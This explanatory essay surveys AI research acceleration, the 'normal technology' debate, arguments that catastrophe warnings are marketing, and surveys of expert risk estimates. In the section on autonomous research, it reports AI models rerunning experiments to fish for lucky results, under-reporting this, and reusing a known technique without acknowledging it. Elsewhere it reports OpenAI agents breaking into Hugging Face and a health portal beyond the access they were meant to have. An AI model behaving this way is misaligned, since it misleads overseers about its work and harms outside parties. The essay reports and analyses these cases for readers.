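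The model's most serious omission is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and even a thousand brilliant researchers would have to take turns if they shared the same chips. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, so that effort is the square root of their product. If the number of chips stays fixed, this halves *λ*. The 1.2 in the first column becomes 0.6, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the last. Progress would accelerate only if *λ* were above 2 before halving. However, better software may reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and companies keep buying chips. The model also leaves out the months it takes to train a large AI system, which faster thinking can't eliminate.

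*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore distinguishes full automation of AI research from "self-sustaining acceleration", which people often assume follows from it. In self-sustaining acceleration, AI alone keeps speeding up progress without any growth in human labour or training chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the condition for this as a "reproduction number", like an epidemic's. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of models, and below 1 the effect dies away. Progress can be fast even when the number is below 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so measuring how fast AI is improving is not enough to tell which column of the table we are in.

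### Programmers with and without AI

The first careful experiment found that AI slowed people down. Between February and June 2025, METR let experienced open-source programmers choose tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the programmers believed AI was making them faster (METR, 2026). METR describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting, and it is a poor guide to current models.

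A second trial, begun in August 2025, had 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the newcomers. Both margins of error include zero, and METR doesn't trust either estimate, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

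A smaller study avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the speed-up reflects only the gain from the older model to the newer one, and the total gain from AI could be larger. The study was a pilot with a single task, which suits AI unusually well because timing the program shows whether each change worked.

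Workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are higher than the early trials suggest. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that figure, and programmers in a 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

### Anthropic's figures

The companies that build the models can use better ones than outsiders can. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain. Infobae, citing the company's securities filing, reported in October that the figure for the third quarter was over 45 times and that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September.

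Anthropic's useful research probably grew less than its code did, because writing code is only part of a researcher's job. If coding took a third of a researcher's week and AI made it instantaneous, the researcher would get through 1.5 times as much work, however many lines of code that involved. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' productivity.

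In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd projected from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. However, Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the 26%, and the remaining work is probably harder to hand over to Claude than the first quarter was.

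### An outside look at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence so far. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

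They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They relied mainly on the company's capability score, the same score on which reasoning models pulled ahead of better text predictors.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Margin of error | 1.5–2.8 times |
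| Range under other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

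Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. That is a reasonable motive, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger from it. But the removals leave the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important question, how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

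The report shows that Anthropic's public statement was too simple. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

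The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The company wrote in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the warning threshold.

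### What a doubling implies

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of the researchers. Suppose that a third of past progress came from larger training runs and two thirds from better methods. If the runs keep growing at the old rate, better methods have to arrive 2.5 times as fast to double the total:

1/3 + 2.5 × 2/3 = 2

If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to finding those methods, labour has to increase by a factor of 2.5 squared, or about six. Cotra uses this reasoning to get a range of four to nine, then raises her estimate to perhaps ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic staff have informally reported a factor of about twelve, but such self-reports are weak evidence.

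A tenfold gain in labour would be extraordinary, so there is reason to look for another explanation of the doubling. nostalgebraist's account of the two companies' separate accelerations offers one, which is that Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI did. Agents were not good enough in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's acceleration. If agents were now driving progress, one might expect the leading models as a group to have sped up twice and to be improving four times as fast as they once did, but they are not improving that fast.

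This explanation fits the public data well, and METR thinks that causes other than AI contributed to the acceleration of late 2025. But it doesn't explain as easily why the faster pace has continued. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are still consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the acceleration is clear once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. "Twice as fast" is also hard to interpret because the score's units are uneven, and Anthropic's models now get nearly everything right on many of the tests used to calculate the score.

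The safest reading is that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI is responsible for a substantial part of the speedup. The 80% figure is a guess by people who saw better evidence than anyone outside the company, so it deserves some weight, but less than a published measurement would.

### Can the models do research alone?

A tool can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Sol helped to make another model, but it used methods that were already known, which is an easier test than inventing new ones.

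Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such a test by Epoch AI. They chose a recent human discovery that the models had not seen, a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. Each model had to do everything itself, from the first idea to the final analysis.

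Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it slowed training. Over similar running times, it achieved 15%, and it seems to have copied earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A person would therefore have to check everything the models reported, which reduces the time they save.

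Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the technique but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the models because the testers chose a human technique that they already knew had succeeded. Most ideas in machine learning fail, and a randomly chosen researcher with the same budget might not have matched that technique either. But a company trying to automate its research needs occasional successes of this size.

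Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two good unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, then asked the researchers who wrote the papers to judge the results. The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers "unambiguously rejected" both of the agents' papers. A second model with different software failed in the same ways. Two papers are a small sample, and researchers may prefer answers that resemble their own, but the wording suggests that the decisions weren't close. The AI company Prime Intellect also ran autonomous research with several recent models and got no fundamentally new method, although some models chose and carried out experiments much better than others.

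These results fit a division of labour in which people choose the questions and judge the answers, while models do most of the work in between. AI can then speed research up a great deal, but the people eventually become the slowest part. If they still do a tenth of the original work, research can never go more than ten times as fast.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to take over that part as well, because much of AI research is easy to score. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he points out that a program can measure how well a model predicts unseen text or how quickly it masters a new video game. Better training data, a large source of past gains, came mostly from filtering and generating text, which is ordinary work for machine-learning researchers. Cindy Wu, one of the critics he answers, objects that choosing a measure that models can't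 exploit is most of the work.

Epoch AI's test supports Wu's side, at least for the models of mid-2026. The test had a clear numerical score, and the models responded by exploiting chance. Prediction is also an imperfect guide to ability, as GPT-4.5 showed. The recent history of mathematics still supports Patel's argument, because models went from failing to solving famous problems within about a year, once training could reward them for correct proofs.

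### Faster progress or an explosion?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI may transform the world but doubts that it will happen through a sudden explosion. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, until perhaps ten years of progress fit into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance within three years because he thinks the evidence is insufficient. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. He also thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

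It is fair to ask for evidence. An explosion requires the feedback to stay strong while ability grows by many orders of magnitude, and one doubling of pace, at a time when companies were also buying more chips, is little evidence for projecting that far. But Erdil and Kokotajlo agree that even Erdil's lower probability is high enough for society to need a plan.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. METR's report is strong evidence about the first stage, since a moderate rise in ability seems to have brought a large rise in labour. It is weaker evidence about the second. It counts against the view that a shortage of computing power would immediately cancel the benefit of extra labour, but the shortage could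 still become severe later. Some new methods may also show their value only in larger training runs, which no amount of skilled labour can replace.

In terms of the growth model, the report shows that effort has risen, but it gives little evidence about whether *λ* exceeds *β* once computing power is scarce. Davidson therefore expects full automation much sooner than he did before, but considers an explosion only moderately more likely. He adds that even without an explosion, automation would probably make progress two or three times as fast, and he doubts that society could cope with that.

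### The time left to correct faults

The speed of this loop affects every other danger, because people find many faults in AI systems only after building them, and repairs take time. Anthropic released a model that no longer failed its blackmail test about four months after publishing the test's results. If the pace of progress doubled, models would gain as much ability in four months as they used to in eight. If each doubling came sooner than the last, a four-month repair would eventually arrive after its intended model had been replaced several times.

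AI is also speeding up some repairs to models, and it helps safety researchers just as it helps their colleagues. The agents that reduced ten known failures in small models took at most two days, but they needed a test for each failure. Noticing an unexpected failure can't be hurried in the same way. Some OpenAI staff had seen early signs of the Hugging Face break-in weeks before, but the company still missed them.

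When models do research, their faults can also carry over to their successors. A model that presents lucky results as discoveries mostly wastes computing power, but if it did the same with a safety test, the company could release a successor with a fault that the test should have caught. Checking the model's work prevents this but slows development, so a company in a close race with competitors has a reason to check less.

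The companies can still choose to wait, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its training after the break-in. But a company that pauses falls further behind when its rivals' research is speeding up.

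## Is this an ordinary technology, and is the talk of catastrophe a distraction?

Research inside AI companies can speed up without the rest of the world speeding up too, because someone still has to turn a better model into a product, and people have to learn to use it and reorganise their work around it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this delay in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the best-known argument that society can handle AI by ordinary means.

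They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world a great deal. They expect the models to keep improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view, because their claim is about what happens outside the laboratory.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

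Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method (such as the language model), developing products (such as coding agents), and adopting those products. Adoption is usually slowest. The first factory owners to buy electric power kept the layout they had built around a steam engine and gained little. The large gains came only once owners had rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

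People adopt technology even more slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it had partly been detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

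Adoption figures from late 2026 mostly fit this account. Fortune, citing the Census Bureau, reported in December that a quarter of American businesses use AI, though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

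The gap appears even among programmers, who adopted AI early. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan suggested this was because writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's work, and AI has not reduced the rest, such as finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result.

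These numbers show that the effects of AI lag well behind its use. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the lag to last for decades, but the numbers don't establish that. Adoption by a quarter of businesses in four years isn't obviously slow, and electricity is only one precedent.

### Keeping capable systems from gaining power

The second step of the argument separates capability from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. Capability alone doesn't give an AI system power either. A model capable of running a bank can't move money unless a bank gives it access.

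Narayanan and Kapoor concentrate on denying AI systems power, whereas people who fear loss of control often assume that very capable systems will gain power whatever anyone does, and so concentrate on giving them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person either starts approving everything without looking or slows the work so much that a less careful competitor wins. They prefer methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving an agent only the passwords its job requires, using a monitor to alert staff when it behaves oddly, and installing a circuit breaker that stops it when it crosses a set limit.

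They also expect dangerous systems to fail early, in small jobs. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owner would then switch it off, and nobody would put it in charge of a factory. They consider deception, in which a system behaves well until it has power, an engineering problem that developers can address with tests, inspection of the system's internals and help from other AI.

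Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero, but further research might settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032. It was either on course or not, and further measurements showed which. Research on misaligned AI might find that the risk is real, so calling it speculative is a reason to do the research rather than to feel reassured.

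Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interest. Experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2026 came close to testing this. Claude got people to give about three times as much of a small bonus to charity as professional canvassers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests like this because people often give to charity willingly. The results don't refute the prediction, but they make it seem less likely to hold.

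### Where the Hugging Face break-in fits

The guide argues that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when it is used rather than when it is developed, which would give society time to prepare. The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with this. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so it harmed another company without any customer adopting it first. OpenAI had also meant the agents to have no internet access, so they had not earned it by doing well in smaller jobs.

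However, the incident supports another part of the argument, because the controls that failed were ordinary ones. Control was possible, but OpenAI, a leading company, had a suitable monitoring system and neglected to apply it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market pressure, backed by regulation, to prevent such neglect. This combination has worked for driverless cars, where the companies with the worst safety records have mostly done badly. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides across the country.

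A regulator can do this because a car in the wrong lane is easy to see, but the breach of the Australian health portal stayed hidden from the government for months. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites that breach and a May incident at RubyGems, a software distribution service, as a sign that companies may report too little. The institute also finds important limits in Europe's reporting duty and thinks American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

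### Resilience or restriction?

Narayanan and Kapoor favor resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it, whatever its source. They doubt that developers can build a model nobody can misuse. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can still catch the fraud. In biology, they would rather check orders for synthetic DNA than try to keep knowledge out of the models.

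"AI as Normal Technology" argues that "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can get powerful AI, is brittle because one leak or one cheaper training method could defeat it. Evidence from 2026 supports this argument, since open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, even in hacking.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of jobs but not of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary rules on what companies may sell. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor grant that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, not on slow adoption.

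Slow adoption may even leave institutions more exposed to attack, because a hospital that takes years to change its software is also slow to install better defences, while an attacker can use a new model the day it appears. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted tests of their security.

Their main worry about restriction is that it would keep growing. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, a government would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps what researchers may publish. They recall that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later lifted most of the controls, and encryption made online banking possible. The comparison fairly describes how governments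 tend to act, but no one could have used encryption to start a pandemic.

They also admit that the American government is bad at what resilience needs, such as passing laws, funding defences and getting agencies to cooperate. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because if governments don't do these things, society will have neither the restrictions nor the resilience.

### If AI automates AI research

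The guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break of that kind. He doubted that automated research would lead directly to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. For example, a new medicine can require 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients.

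This is a good reason to doubt that AI will suddenly cure every disease. It is less reassuring about hacking, where an agent can try an attack and see the result within minutes. Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere near the great "Eureka moments" of science. In October OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Mathematics may be a special case because programs can check proofs, but Narayanan's claim about creativity already needs revising.

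Narayanan's evidence on reliability has held up better. Over about two years, leading models became much more accurate on two agent benchmarks, but their reliability, which includes how consistently they succeed at the same task, rose by only five to ten percentage points. That gives employers a good reason to adopt agents slowly, though unreliability matters less to an attacker who can tolerate failed attempts.

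### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Some critics object to the warnings themselves. A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes and disputes that line. The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a widely read resignation post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against personal attacks and thought the post was useful evidence of opinion inside the companies. But he argued that the constant attention to "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made AI's real harms worse.

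The claim that talk of catastrophe is a distraction is partly about psychology, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. Different groups read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. All participants then rated several kinds of outcome.

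Reading the items about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for testing many hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

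The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about deepfakes. They can't show what happens to limited resources, such as a parliament's time or a foundation's budget. Reading five news items is very different from hearing the same message for three years.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) divides the institutional version of the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, and turns companies' and politicians' attention to the future. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harm.

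They find little support for either. ChatGPT itself is a simpler explanation for the boom in investment, and executives have dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down. In 2024, California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The researchers accept that there can be some trade-offs. Their paper mainly shows that the critics haven't proved their case, but it doesn't show that no distraction occurred. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

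In the same paper, Swoboda and colleagues consider the argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still stop a dangerous AI. People could decline to build it, keep it away from weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues trust the early checkpoints more than the late ones, because a superintelligence might persuade or trick the people in charge into letting it through. But even an early checkpoint doesn't help if nobody recognises it, as happened when OpenAI missed warnings before the break-in.

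Warnings of extinction may not hold people's attention well enough to distract them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Meanwhile, politicians have acted on present harms, for example through the European ban on nudification tools.

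The two sides have a more serious conflict over policy. Incident reporting helps against both present and future harms. But restricting open-weight models, while it might reduce the risk of losing control of AI, would also give a few companies more power, one of the critics' greatest fears. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that compromise won't resolve conflicts like this.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

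The communication scholar Michael Serazio argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that companies selling AI have an obvious reason to make it sound powerful. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars, and investors paying that much want to hear that the product will change everything. A warning that AI could end civilisation suggests that it is also capable of everyday office work. Serazio grants that the risks may be real, and thinks a warning can work as advertising whether or not the speaker intends it to.

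LeCun holds the opposite view of its effect. He told Forlini that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", because it terrifies the public. He has a commercial interest too, since his company is developing a rival kind of AI for industry, as Constantin notes. Both views could be right, because the same warning can attract investors and alarm voters, and AI is already unpopular in the United States.

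The companies' advertisements give some support to LeCun, because in them the companies seem to assume that convenience sells better than fear. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. Companies suggest that AI can organise a book club or help with a eulogy.

The argument that companies warn of danger as marketing explains vague warnings better than specific ones. A company can sound important by saying that a future system might be too powerful to control, but it sounds careless when it admits that its agents entered a government health portal. In 2024, according to a Washington Post report cited by Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from telling regulators about safety risks. A company that saw every danger as good publicity would have no reason to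 do that.

Some critics also suspect that companies want rules that keep out competitors. A costly licence for powerful models would be a much smaller burden for OpenAI than for a university or a small rival. So it matters whether a company also supports rules that would restrict its own work.

### Proposals to limit the companies themselves

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web, the two said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

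They suggest perplexity as the measure, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without showing their safeguards.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 showed that his first objection is well founded. More reinforcement learning is also a safety concern, since it can reward cheating.

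These proposals would require large sacrifices from the companies if they took effect, which counts against the simplest marketing theory. But neither company has given anything up under them so far, because each limit depends on an agreement with competitors. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, took a similar position in *Import AI 458* (2026), writing that slowing AI down would probably be good if possible, but that fast development continues without global coordination. Both a sincere company and one that expected no agreement would say this, so acting alone is better evidence of sincerity, as when OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold.

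### What a motive can and cannot show

AI companies' motives affect how far to trust their word, but not whether AI is dangerous. Similarly, a company that sells burglar alarms profits from the fear of burglary, but you would check police records to find out how many burglaries there are.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that you think there is a 10% chance that a certain danger is real. If a company would warn of it 80% of the time when it is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, the company's warning should raise your estimate only to about 13%. If an independent scientist would warn of it 60% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, the scientist's warning should raise your estimate from 10% to 40%. Anyone who sees the companies' warnings as a sales pitch should therefore mostly ignore them, but has no reason to lower their estimate of the danger.

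The argument that warnings of catastrophe are marketing hardly applies to Hinton, who left Google before he spoke freely, or to Bengio, whose warnings don't help sell a product. People also have motives for disbelieving the warnings. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay may be popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and its author admits to sharing the wish.

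## What do experts expect, and how good have forecasts been?

Hinton and Bengio are only two scientists, and LeCun, who shared their prize, thinks they are wrong. Surveys give a better idea of how common each view is among AI researchers, though knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at predicting its future.

### The largest survey

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. One question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers. The researchers disagreed widely, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk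 (2026) points out in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*.

Grace and colleagues put two other versions of the question to different random groups.

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
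| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, even though extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI by any means. Most of the difference arises because people prefer round numbers. Hardly anyone in the first group chose a figure between 5% and 10%, so a rise of four percentage points in the share answering 10% or more was enough to double the median.

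Most of the researchers (68%) thought that AI able to outdo people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. More than half of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

### Dates that moved by decades

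The survey also asked when machines would be able to do all human work better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which the respondents, taken together, saw a 50% chance of this.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out.

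The two rows describe nearly the same achievement, since occupations consist of tasks, but in 2023 the dates were about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The form of the question mattered too. For tasks, researchers who had to name the year of a 50% chance put it 17 years away. Others had to give probabilities for fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, which takes several further judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

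Wording can have a much larger effect on estimates of small probabilities. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Two ways of asking produced answers almost a millionfold apart, with the lower estimates coming from people who first saw the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less affected by how the question is asked.

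### Who answers

Only 15% of the invited researchers took part. According to an earlier version of the paper by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), the invitations were vague about the subject and offered $50, so that people without strong views would answer too. Most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, but those who didn't respond might still think differently. If they were half as likely as respondents to put the risk at 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 27%, compared with 47% among respondents.

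Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered nearly the same question before it began, and their median was in the 40–60% range. Selection can also work the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

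Many of these experts also lack expertise in AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many skilled machine-learning researchers had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. This may be because studying the arguments makes people more worried, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

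### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, the research project that ran the 2023 survey, summed up the next round as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought" in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A survey reported in November 2026 found that more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, 35% thought slower progress would be best for humanity. The questions and samples differ, so the change in opinion may be smaller than it looks.

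Sceptics more often cite a survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. About three quarters of the respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. This is good evidence that LeCun's doubts about language models are widely shared. But the question did not cover whether AI could be dangerous before it reached general intelligence, whether current methods plus one new idea would be enough to reach it, or when it would arrive. Hassabis could have answered with the majority and still given general intelligence an even chance of arriving within the decade. It was also unclear what counted as a current approach, because reasoning models had only just appeared.

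### Superforecasters and specialists

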